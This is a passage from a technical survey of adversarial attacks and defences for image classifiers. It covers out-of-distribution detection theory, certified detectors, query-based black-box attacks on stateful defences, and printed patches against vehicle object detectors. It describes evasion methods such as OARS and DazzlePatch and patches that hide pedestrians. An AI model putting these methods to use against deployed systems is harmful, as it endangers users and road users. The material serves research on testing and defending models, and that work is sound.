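The theorem implies that any detector treating high softmax confidence as a sign of familiarity fails on these inputs. Hein and colleagues go further and conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify them. That is too strong, because the logits eventually become far larger than on any training image, and a detector could flag unusually large logits.

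The problem comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training point. Far from all the training points, every logit approaches zero, so every class gets about the same probability.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem does not strictly apply. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they scaled up random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. They compared ordinary networks with ones trained by ACET, a method that attacks noise images during training and trains the network to give low confidence on the results.

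| Training data | Median scale factor, ordinary | Still over 95% confident in valid range, ordinary | Median scale factor, ACET | Still over 95% confident in valid range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

For ordinary networks, the construction in the proof therefore produces valid images that a confidence-based detector would accept. ACET removed nearly all of these images on three of the datasets and about half on SVHN. It also improved detection of some unaltered images, but less when they resembled the training data. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC rose from 0.035 to 0.999 against attacked noise and from 0.850 to 0.981 against SVHN digits, but stayed at about 0.85 against CIFAR-100 photographs.

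The theorem applies directly to sensor readings with no natural limit. A simple range check would block inputs outside the expected range, but not unfamiliar inputs within it.

### When OOD detection is learnable

Another kind of theorem concerns whether any training method could produce a good OOD detector when there is no attacker. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the task learnable for a set of possible situations if some algorithm, trained only on in-distribution data, approaches the lowest achievable error in all of them as the amount of data grows.

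Researchers have proved that no algorithm can learn out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in every situation. Where ordinary and OOD inputs overlap, a detector should accept an input if OOD inputs are rare and flag it if they are common, but the training data contain no information about how common they are.

Even when ordinary and OOD inputs don't overlap, fully connected networks can learn to detect OOD inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but CIFAR-10's format allows about $10^{7398}$ of them. In the one-class case, the theorem also requires a model that can represent almost every way of dividing these images into ordinary and OOD.

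*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result by removing any limit on the model. However many training images a learner has, OOD inputs might lie in the gaps between them. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\pi(1-\pi)$ in every case where in-distribution and OOD inputs don't overlap. With 10% OOD inputs, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of accepting everything.

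They also found assumptions that make the task possible. If every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all ordinary ones, a detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training image and flag the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false-alarm rate falls as the training set grows. If the ordinary data also lie within a region of known size, the engineer can work out in advance how many images are enough. Otherwise the method still succeeds eventually, but no single number of images is enough in every situation. Limiting how abruptly the density of ordinary or OOD inputs can change makes the task possible in a similar way.

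Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties. Fang and colleagues similarly show that detection is learnable when OOD images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. This fits the large differences between OOD sets in the benchmark results.

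Neither paper includes an attacker, but the distance-based detector is simple enough to extend to that case. If an attacker can move any input by $\epsilon$, the detector must shrink its acceptance radius to $\tau-\epsilon$ to keep catching every OOD input. That radius must also exceed $\epsilon$ to avoid false alarms on ordinary inputs the attacker has altered, so the method needs $\tau > 2\epsilon$. An engineer would have to establish this separation for every source of OOD inputs, including those that closely resemble the training data.

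## Detectors with certified bounds

A detector that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. The ATOM paper reported nearly perfect detection of attacked OOD images at a budget of 8/255. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked the ATOM paper's own CIFAR-10 network at a budget of only 0.01, or 2.55/255. The network's AUROC against altered CIFAR-100 images fell to 0.144.

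A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee about every input within the perturbation budget, including those that no attack has found. Take a detector that flags images on which the network has low confidence. If an attack raises the network's confidence on an OOD image to 0.5, the worst case is at least 0.5, and a certified bound of 0.8 guarantees that no attack within the budget can raise it above 0.8.

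The guaranteed AUROC is the AUROC after replacing each OOD image's confidence with its certified upper limit. Suppose two ordinary images have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and an OOD image has a confidence of 0.5 under attack and a certified limit of 0.8. The AUROC under attack is 1 because 0.5 is below both ordinary confidences. The guaranteed AUROC is 0.5 because 0.8 is below only one of them. The true worst case lies between the two. The certified OOD detectors described here assume that the attacker alters only the OOD images.

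### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get such a limit is to track the range of values that each unit of the network can take. Suppose a detector is a single unit that computes ReLU(2a − b) and flags any input that scores below 1.0. An OOD input has a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.3 and 0.5. The score is highest when a is large and b is small, at 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and lowest in the opposite case, at 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Every score the attacker can reach is below 1.0, so no allowed change evades the detector.

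For a whole layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the calculation separates the positive weights $W_+$ from the negative ones $W_-$. If the layer's inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W_+ l + W_- u + b) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(W_+ u + W_- l + b)$$

These limits become the input range for the next layer, and so on to the output.

The method is fast, but it ignores how units' values depend on each other. Suppose a second unit also computes ReLU(2a − b), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, yet interval bounds allow anything from −0.6 to 0.6. This excess width can grow with every layer, so the bounds for an ordinary deep network are usually too wide to be useful. Engineers therefore train the network to keep its intervals narrow.

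### GOOD

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used this kind of training to keep a classifier's confidence low around OOD images. Interval bounds give an upper limit $\bar u_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$ within the budget, with $\bar u_{kk}=0$. The confidence then cannot exceed

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-\bar u_{kl}}}$$

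If no logit of a ten-class classifier can exceed another by more than 1, its confidence is at most $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or 23%. The lowest possible confidence is 10%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD guaranteed that a CIFAR-10 network's confidence would stay below 22.7% under any change of up to 0.01 per pixel value.

GOOD trains the network to label ordinary images correctly and to keep the largest $\bar u_{kl}$ small on a large collection of unrelated photographs. One version applies the worst-case limit to all of these photographs. Another applies it only to the 80% of each batch that have the lowest limits, and treats the rest as unaltered. The table gives results on OOD sets that the networks did not see in training:

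| Network and L-infinity budget | OOD images | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | grey photographs | 98.7% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | handwritten letters | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 (80% version) | CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
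| CIFAR-10, 0.01 (full version) | CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

For SVHN, guaranteed detection is almost perfect at a budget close to 8/255. But the MNIST network's guaranteed AUROC is 0.994 on photographs and only 0.033 on letters, which look much more like digits. For letters, the true worst-case AUROC could be anywhere between 0.033 and 0.538.

On CIFAR-10, the full version has a better guarantee but is worse at detecting unaltered OOD images than a network with no OOD training, which reaches 0.843. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, some of which show objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. The network can keep its confidence low on those photographs only by also lowering it on ordinary images.

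GOOD loses almost no accuracy compared with an ordinary network of the same shallow design, as Bitterwolf and colleagues report, but an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 95.0% on CIFAR-10. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the original code, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

### ProoD

Their own method, ProoD, avoids this loss by certifying a separate, smaller network. This discriminator has five layers and outputs $d(x)$, the probability that $x$ is in-distribution. An ordinary classifier of any size supplies the label probabilities $p_y(x)$, and the system's final output for each of the $K$ classes is

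$$d(x)\,p_y(x) + \frac{1-d(x)}{K}$$

If the discriminator considers an input unfamiliar, all classes get nearly equal probabilities. Since $p_y$ cannot exceed 1, the final confidence within the budget is at most

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} d(x+\delta)$$

With ten classes and a certified upper bound of 0.2 on $d$, the confidence cannot exceed 0.28, even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain. Only the discriminator needs interval bounds. The final output also keeps the classifier's ranking of the labels, so adding the discriminator to an existing classifier does not change its accuracy.

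The discriminator is trained on equal numbers of ordinary and OOD images, so it tends to underestimate how likely an input is to be ordinary. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to its logit before they train the classifier. Adding 3 is equivalent to assuming that ordinary inputs are about 20 times as common as OOD ones. The added constant also weakens the guarantee. If the certified upper bound on the discriminator's logit is −1, the confidence on a ten-class task is at most 0.34. Adding 3 to the logit raises this maximum confidence to 0.89.

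The table compares ProoD with outlier exposure, the uncertified training method it builds on. The budget is 0.01, and the miss rates are measured at a 5% false-alarm rate. Restricted ImageNet contains nine types of animals.

| Network | OOD images | Outlier exposure AUROC, unaltered | ProoD AUROC, unaltered | ProoD guaranteed AUROC | ProoD miss rate, unaltered | Certified limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
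| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.461 | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.533 | 9.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.774 | 0.766 | 0.173 | 82.2% | 100% |
| Restricted ImageNet | flowers | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.575 | 18.5% | 100% |
| Restricted ImageNet | aircraft | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.674 | 0.5% | 100% |

Accuracy is within 0.2 points of outlier exposure on all three networks, and detection of unaltered images is about the same. The bounds are also tight, since the AUROC under the strongest attacks was never more than 1.4 points above the guaranteed value on the main test sets. At a budget of 8/255, the guaranteed AUROC for the first row falls from 0.461 to 0.392.

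The last column is what matters for a deployed system, and it shows almost no guarantee. This can happen even when the guaranteed AUROC is above 0.5. Suppose every OOD image has a certified upper limit of 0.8 on its confidence, and 55 of 100 ordinary images have a confidence above 0.8. The guaranteed AUROC is then 0.55. But a threshold that lets 95 of the ordinary images pass has to be below 0.8, so the certificate does not rule out that every OOD image passes too.

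In the first row, attacks got 99.7% of the altered images past the detector. The certified limit of 99.9% is therefore nearly exact, and better mathematics could barely lower it.

Used alone, the discriminator from Meinke and colleagues gives a useful bound on the miss rate, although they write that such bounds are beyond all current methods. On Restricted ImageNet, at a 5% false-alarm rate, it misses at most 65.2% of altered flowers, 63.7% of cars and 67.8% of aircraft. An engineer could run it alongside the classifier's confidence and flag an input if either raises an alarm. This would certify the detection of about a third of such images and raise the false-alarm rate by up to 5 percentage points. For the CIFAR-10 network, the certified share is only 12.5% of altered CIFAR-100 images.

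The proof behind these percentages covers every small change to each test image, but only for the images the evaluator chose. For the CIFAR-10 version of ProoD, the guaranteed AUROC ranges from 0.350 on uniform noise to 0.822 on crops from LSUN, a set of scene photographs. An engineer has to compute the bounds again for each new source of OOD images.

ProoD also has a guarantee far from the training data, where Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU networks become overconfident. The discriminator's last hidden units cannot be negative, and all the weights on them are negative by design. As an input moves outwards along a line, each of these units eventually stays constant or grows. If any of them grows, the discriminator's logit falls without limit, $d$ approaches zero and the final confidence approaches $1/K$. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which no unit grows,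 but the confidence still fell in all 100 directions the search produced.

### Median smoothing

Interval bounds require a network trained for them, but randomised smoothing works with almost any network because it treats the score as a black box and adds noise to the input. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that uses the median score of many noisy copies of the input.

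Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker may change the image by an L2 distance of up to $\epsilon$. Let $h_p(x)$ be the score that a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$ do not exceed, so that $h_{0.5}$ is the median. For every change within the budget,

$$h_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; h_{0.5}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

If $\epsilon$ equals $\sigma$, the median after the attack must lie between the 15.9th percentile ($\Phi(-1)$) and the 84.1st percentile ($\Phi(1)$) of the original scores.

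The proof uses a bound on how much a shift can change the share $F$ of noisy copies that score at most some value $t$. A shift of $\epsilon$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(F)$ by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$. If $t is the 84.1st percentile before the shift, $\Phi^{-1}(F)$ starts at 1. After a shift of one standard deviation, it is at least 0, so at least half of the copies still score $t$ or less and the median is at most $t$.

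Suppose an OOD image's noisy copies have a median confidence of 0.55, a 15.9th percentile of 0.42 and an 84.1st percentile of 0.61. After any change of up to $\sigma$, the median will stay between 0.42 and 0.61, so a detector that flags medians below 0.7 will still flag the image. Smoothing with the average gives a weaker limit. If the average is also 0.55 and scores are known only to lie between 0 and 1, the same change could move it anywhere from 0.19 to 0.87. For scores with no fixed range, such as energy or Mahalanobis distance, the average has no finite limit, while the median's limits still apply.

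Chiang and colleagues applied the method to networks that locate objects in photographs. They smoothed each coordinate of each predicted box, and counted a box as certified if its label could not change and its worst-case position still overlapped the true box enough. With $\sigma$ at 0.25 and an L2 budget of 0.36, the bounds on each coordinate are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles, which they estimated from 2,000 noisy copies of each image.

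Average precision combines how many objects a network finds with how many of its boxes are right. The original network scored 48.7%. Smoothing lowered this to 32.0% without an attack, and the certified value was 4.2%. Part of the difficulty is matching boxes across noisy copies, which a detector with a single score does not have to do. Under attack, the share of objects found fell by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that the bound is probably loose. But the attack may have been weak, since it took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies.

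ROSS also uses the median of noisy copies, but Stoica and colleagues do not compute this bound and claim only empirical resistance to attacks. The bound would be very small at their settings. With 25 copies, the 88.7th percentile is the highest that the top score exceeds with 95% confidence. That corresponds to a shift of 1.21 standard deviations. ROSS uses a standard deviation of 0.1, so the certified L2 budget is about 0.12, or roughly half a brightness step per pixel value on CIFAR-10 if spread evenly.

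The attacks in the ROSS tests were far larger. An L-infinity change of 2/255 can have an L2 size of 0.43, which is more than four standard deviations of the noise. Certifying against a change of that size would take over 400,000 noisy copies of the input, and the certified limit would be close to the highest score among them.

### Altered in-distribution images

GOOD and ProoD don't protect the classifier against attacks that start from an ordinary image. A certified classifier can defend against these attacks because its label can be proven to stay the same everywhere within some distance of an input. Tramèr points out that such a proof can replace the slow search in his construction of a detector from a robust classifier. The resulting detector may flag more images than necessary because the proof can fail on an image whose label is stable.

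Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network to either label or flag each image, with a single certificate covering both options. On CIFAR-10, its certified robust accuracy with detection was 37% at a distance of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. A certified classifier of the time reached similar accuracy, 39% and 33%, at half those distances, which is consistent with Tramèr's theorem.

At the same distance of 8/255, letting the network flag images raised the certified share from 33% to 37%. For the other 63%, either the network misclassified or flagged the unaltered image, or the bounds could not rule out an attack that produces a wrong label without being flagged. Adversarially trained classifiers correctly label about 71% of images under attack at this distance, but that figure depends on the attacks that researchers have tried.

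### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when an attacker raises the score of the true label above the threshold $q$. Smoothing limits how far the score can rise, so an engineer can restore the guarantee by raising the threshold by the same amount. Let the score of each label be one minus its average probability over noisy copies of the image, and use the same smoothed scores to calculate $q$ from unaltered calibration images. The bound for averages that Chiang and colleagues take from earlier work then gives the new threshold:

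$$q' = \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The true label of an unaltered image has a score of at most $q$ at least 90% of the time. An attack can raise such a score to at most $q'$, so the set of labels with scores up to $q'$ still contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

With the earlier threshold of 0.7 and a budget of one standard deviation, $q'$ is 0.936, which lowers the minimum probability for including a label from 0.3 to 0.064. The overconfidence attack on image 2 gave cat, dog and horse probabilities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. If these are smoothed probabilities, the old set contains only "dog", while the new one also contains "cat", the true label.

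Certification makes the label sets larger for every image, attacked or not. An ordinary photograph with probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 that used to get one label now gets all three. In practice, the engineer also has to allow for the error in estimating the averages from a limited number of copies.

Interval bounds can serve the same purpose without noise. The system computes a lower bound on each label's score over all images within the budget of the one it receives, and includes the label if that bound is at most $q$. The original image is one of these images, so its true label stays in the set whenever that label's original score was at most $q$.

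Neither version stops underconfidence attacks, and neither guarantee applies to OOD inputs, which have no true label for the set to contain.

### Changes outside the budget

Each of these certificates covers only changes within a budget set by a single distance measure, and most of the budgets are small. On CIFAR-10, the main GOOD and ProoD results cover changes of up to 2.55 brightness steps per pixel value, about a third of the usual 8. The L2 budget of 0.36 in the object-detection tests is too small to turn a single black pixel white.

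A sticker easily exceeds these limits. Changing a 5 × 5 block from black to white changes each pixel value in the block by 1.0, a hundred times the L-infinity budget of 0.01. The L2 size of this change is 8.7, about 24 times the object-detection budget. Chiang and colleagues leave patch attacks to future work. Moving the camera slightly can also exceed the budget, because pixels along the edge of an object may change from dark to light.

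Certificates also do not restrict which image the attacker starts from. At a 5% false-alarm rate, ProoD accepts 18.5% of unaltered flower photographs as animals, so an attacker who can choose the photograph may not need to alter it.

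## Attacks with limited access, in the physical world and in the field

Most of the attacks described so far used the parameters of both the network and the detector. Online services and carmakers usually keep these secret, so a defender may object that white-box results exaggerate the danger. An attacker without the parameters can either train a substitute model and attack that, or send inputs to the real system and learn from its outputs.

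### Attacks on a substitute

Carlini and Wagner tested the first option by splitting the MNIST training set in half and training one protected network on each half. They attacked the first network with full access to it, then checked whether the resulting images also fooled the second. For two of the detectors, they withheld less from the attacker, as the table shows.

| Detector | Hidden from the attacker | Success | Distortion |
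|---|---|---|---|
| None | Network's parameters | 98% | 5.1 |
| Network retrained with an "adversarial" class | Network's parameters | 98% | 5.3 |
| Second network that reads hidden layers | Detector's parameters only | 84%, or 98% with more distortion | 28% higher for the 98% |
| Kernel density estimation | Defender's training images | As in the white-box attack | Unchanged |
| Variance across dropout passes | Network's parameters | 90%, or 98% with more distortion | 15% higher for the 98%, at 4.23 |

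Hiding the network's parameters made the attack harder even without a detector. The average distortion was then 5.1, compared with 2.05 for the white-box attack, because an image that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's. The retrained detector added only 4% to that distortion, so most of the protection in that row comes from the hidden parameters.

An attacker can make adversarial images transfer better by raising $\kappa$, the margin by which the target label must lead the others. Raising it increased the success rate against the hidden-layer detector from 84% to 98%. That test favoured the attacker, who already knew the classifier's parameters. It also used MNIST, although the detector's designers had claimed robustness only on CIFAR-10.

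Hiding the dropout detector's parameters added little, because the white-box attack already had to work on unseen dropout patterns.

In all of these tests, the attacker knew how the defender had trained the detector and had data from the same source. An attacker who had to guess the design and collect their own images would probably do worse, but these experiments do not measure by how much.

### Attacks that only send queries

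The second option needs no substitute. Some systems return a probability for each class, and an attacker can estimate a gradient from those numbers. The attack called natural evolution strategies (NES) adds $n$ random patterns $u_i$ to the image, scaled by a small number $\sigma$, and computes

$$\nabla L(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

Suppose the image is a single pixel, $\sigma$ is 0.01, and the attacker tries $u = 1$ and $u = -1$. If the losses are 0.52 and 0.48, the estimate is (0.52 − 0.48)/0.02 = 2, so making the pixel brighter raises the loss. An image with thousands of pixel values needs far more queries.

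Other attacks do not estimate gradients. The Square attack changes random square blocks of the image and keeps any change that raises the loss. The Boundary attack needs only the label that the system returns. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it in small steps towards the original, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

The number of queries varies widely between attacks. On an undefended ImageNet network, *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured an average of 108 for Square, about 5,800 for Boundary and about 13,300 for NES.

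Many of these queries are slight variations on one image, so a defender can look for similar queries. A query-sequence detector, also called a stateful defence, stores past queries and flags a new one that is too similar to any of them. The earliest version kept a separate history for each account and banned the account after a match. An attacker could get round this by opening more accounts, and the Square attack needed only two accounts.

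*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that searches the queries of all users together. It works in four steps:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Split the image into short segments and compute a hash of each, a bit string that is the same for identical segments and almost certainly different otherwise.
3. Keep 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if about half of its fingerprint matches that of an earlier query.

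PIHA, a later detector, instead smooths the image and hashes its texture block by block. Blacklight's designers reported that no standard attack succeeded against Blacklight. They expected the operator to clear the store once a day and estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years.

### Using the rejections

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the 0% success rate. But in those tests the attack ended at the first rejected query, so the figure describes an attacker who gives up at that point. An attacker who continues can learn from the rejection which queries the detector treats as similar.

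Their strategy, oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), has two parts. The attacker first sends test queries to find the smallest change that usually avoids a match. For NES, this means increasing $\sigma$ until the rejection rate falls to a chosen level. During the attack itself, the attacker replaces every rejected query with a new random one. The table gives the success rates of four attacks with OARS, and the average number of queries when they succeeded, for a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255):

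| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 92% (8,578) |
| Square | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 87% (203) |
| SurFree | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 100% (1,892) |
| Boundary | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 46% (1,278) |

Without OARS, all four attacks had a 0% success rate against Blacklight, and the best reached 28% against PIHA on ImageNet. OARS helps some attacks more than others, but an attacker can choose the best one, and with OARS at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time for every dataset and detector in the study. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries cost $1 to $18 on commercial services.

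An earlier adaptive strategy rotated, shifted and zoomed each query at random to disguise it. This also made the answers less useful, and most attacks using the strategy succeeded less than 5% of the time. As with the dropout detector, a weak adaptive attack had made the defence look much stronger than it was.

### AdvQDet and DazzlePatch

Wang and colleagues' detector, AdvQDet, removes both things that OARS relies on. It compares images using a version of CLIP's image encoder trained to give similar features to any two altered copies of the same picture, so larger random changes no longer avoid a match. When it finds a match, it can return the stored answer to the earlier query, which gives the attacker no new information about the network.

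In Wang and colleagues' tests, all six attacks combined with OARS had a success rate of 0%, and AdvQDet detected them after about three queries on average. Even when they attacked the encoder directly with full knowledge of its parameters, the similarity crossed the detection threshold within five queries. They acknowledge that AdvQDet cannot stop transfer attacks, because an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model sends only one query.

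Ali, Azad and colleagues confirmed in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the OARS attack fails against the AdvQDet detector. AdvQDet flagged all but the first three of 700 queries, and OARS had used those three for calibration. The researchers then designed DazzlePatch, an attack that hides the repeated image inside other pictures.

DazzlePatch cuts out the centre of the target image, for example 160 × 160 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, and pastes it onto a different photograph for every query in a run. The photographs showed snowmobiles and snowploughs. The Square attack optimises the centre while the border keeps changing. The attacker then restores the original border, so the final image is within the perturbation budget even though none of the queries were.

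Restoring the border can also restore the correct label. DazzlePatch therefore continues after the first wrong answer until the network is more confident in that answer. This step raised the success rate of a single run from 13.5% to 21.0%.

The table shows cumulative success rates on 200 ImageNet images. Each run restarts with new random choices, and the budget grows in the last two rows.

| Runs | Budget | Square attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch against random cropping |
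|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

DazzlePatch's 75.5% was measured at a budget of 0.09, which is about 23/255, nearly three times the usual 8/255. At 0.05, the budget used in AdvQDet's own tests, it reached 39.0%. The Square attack also reached 49.0% in the last row even though AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of its queries. Many of its successes probably came from the few queries before the first flag, because a query-sequence detector cannot detect those.

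The restarts also depend on the operator clearing the stored queries between runs. With daily resets, 22 runs would take three weeks. AdvQDet flagged 41% to 55% of DazzlePatch's queries, so an operator who investigated flags would have plenty of warning. The attack works against a system whose only response to a flag is to return a stored answer.

The last column shows the effect of adding input randomisation, in which the system crops each image at random and enlarges the result. This removes part of the borrowed border and exposes the repeated centre. It lowered the success rate after 22 runs by 26.5 percentage points. But when Ali and colleagues allowed 5,000 queries, made the centre smaller and averaged over 20 borders per step, the success rate of a single run rose from 11% to 17%, and the share of flagged queries fell to 17%. The attack took more effort with randomisation, and the table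 does not show how well a more determined attacker could do.

AdvQDet also raises many false alarms on images that naturally look alike. On German traffic signs, with the similarity threshold that Wang and colleagues used for that dataset, it flagged 32% of 30 km/h signs and 73% of 80 km/h signs for resembling signs of a different class, but only 0.5% of stop signs. If the system responds with the stored answer, an honest user who submits an image of one speed limit sign may get back the label for another.

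Two other detectors were said to resist OARS. Query provenance analysis links similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious ones. Its designers had tested it mostly with L2 budgets, where the Square attack succeeded 1% of the time. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time in a single run. GWAD looks for patterns in how each query differs from the last. The Square attack defeated it on 63.7% of CIFAR-10 images while staying within the distortion limit set by GWAD's designers.

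In the most recent proposal, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) first show that an attacker can alter an image slightly so that Blacklight's hash no longer matches it to earlier versions, without the many test queries that OARS needs. Their detector uses a hash with hidden random settings to find similar queries, then checks whether the class probabilities are correlated over time. An attack should produce such a correlation because it chooses each query based on earlier answers, while similar-looking frames from a surveillance camera should not.

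They report that it caught every attack sequence with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with up to 42% for earlier detectors, and that it resisted OARS. The designers chose and ran the attacks themselves, as AdvQDet's designers had. The assumption about ordinary video also seems doubtful for a moving camera. As a car approaches a sign, the network's confidence may rise steadily from frame to frame, so it can be correlated over time even without an attack.

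### Printed patches and moving cars

Query-sequence detectors suit online services, where the operator sees every query. They offer little protection to a car's camera, because consecutive frames are nearly identical even without an attack, and an attacker can develop a patch on other networks before placing it in the camera's view.

In a physical attack, the attacker does not control the exact pixels, because distance, angle and light change how an object appears. Attackers usually deal with this by optimising the average result over many random changes in brightness, size and rotation, much as they have averaged over a detector's random noise.

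Sehwag and colleagues used this method to print objects that a traffic-sign system would mistake for real signs. One version altered a logo too slightly for people to notice, and another filled a sign-shaped area with an unrestricted pattern. Under a range of physical conditions, the second version received the intended label 95.2% of the time from a network that was 98.5% accurate on ordinary test images. This shows that an attack using OOD inputs can still work after the inputs are printed and photographed. An OOD detector should flag such inputs, but the system they describe did not have one, so the result does not show whether the attack would also get past a detector.

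Driving systems also use object detectors, which are networks that locate people and vehicles in each frame. These networks are the attacker's target and do not flag untrustworthy inputs. A typical attack uses a printed patch to make the object detector miss a person.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a test of defences against printed patches. The researchers photographed the patches with a phone and ran the resulting 540 frames through methods that find and suppress patches. LGS and NAPGuard effectively removed the patch. PAD had done well on digital images but did worse than many others on the photographs, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them, an error as dangerous as the attack in a system meant to avoid pedestrians.

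LGS and NAPGuard succeeded against patches that target the object-locating network. An attacker who knew about either defence could optimise the patch against it too, and the attacks on other detectors give good reason to expect that this would help. In the same test, distance and brighter light weakened the patch. The network's average precision was 60% up close and 85% at nine metres.

That matters for a moving vehicle because a car at 50 km/h covers nine metres in about 0.65 seconds. A patch that works only at close range may hide a person from a car that has already detected them. The outcome then depends on whether the system retains detections from earlier frames, which cannot be tested with still photographs.

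*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test closer to real driving. The researchers fixed a patch printed on A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed it with a phone inside a car moving at about 7 km/h. The network located the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when it carried the patch.

The networks analysed phone footage recorded from a moving car but did not control the car. The car moved at walking pace, so the test provides little evidence about normal driving. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not keep the background, lighting and relative position exactly the same in the two recordings. The trial did not include a detector, so it did not test whether the patch could evade one.

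Attackers also don't need to know which network a car uses. Xue (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a single patch against several networks at once, adjusting the weight of each along the way. In both digital and real-world tests, the patch was more effective than earlier ones against networks it was not designed for. This is the physical counterpart of attacking a substitute model, and it weakens the argument that keeping a network's parameters secret protects a vehicle. But the tests compared patches with each other, so they do not show how an uncertainty or out-of-distribution detector would perform against any of them.

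A physical patch also risks exposing the attacker, since it stays in view and affects every vehicle that passes. Partly to reduce this risk, *SwitchPatch* (2025) proposes a patch whose effect depends on conditions such as lighting, so that the attacker can activate it by shining a light on it. An inspector who drove past the patch in ordinary light might find nothing wrong, and testing a detector in that light would not cover the patch's active state.

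### Evidence from systems in use

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial online content moderation model, which gives each image a probability of being safe, suggestive, explicit, gory or drug-related. They started from 30 images of digits, clothing and random noise, all of which the model had labelled safe. Using only the returned probabilities, they got the model to assign every image to each of the four other categories. This took 3,000 queries on average, and the model's mean confidence in the wrong category was 0.7.

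The purpose of such an attack would be to overwhelm human moderators with harmless images. It corresponds to the third attack aim, having an ordinary input falsely flagged, except that the moderation model itself does the flagging. The account mentions neither an OOD detector nor a query-sequence detector, and whatever protection the service had did not stop the attack.

As an example of the same harm without an attacker, they cite reports that software London's Metropolitan Police used to find nude photographs often flagged pictures of deserts, which are common wallpapers but were novel inputs to the software.

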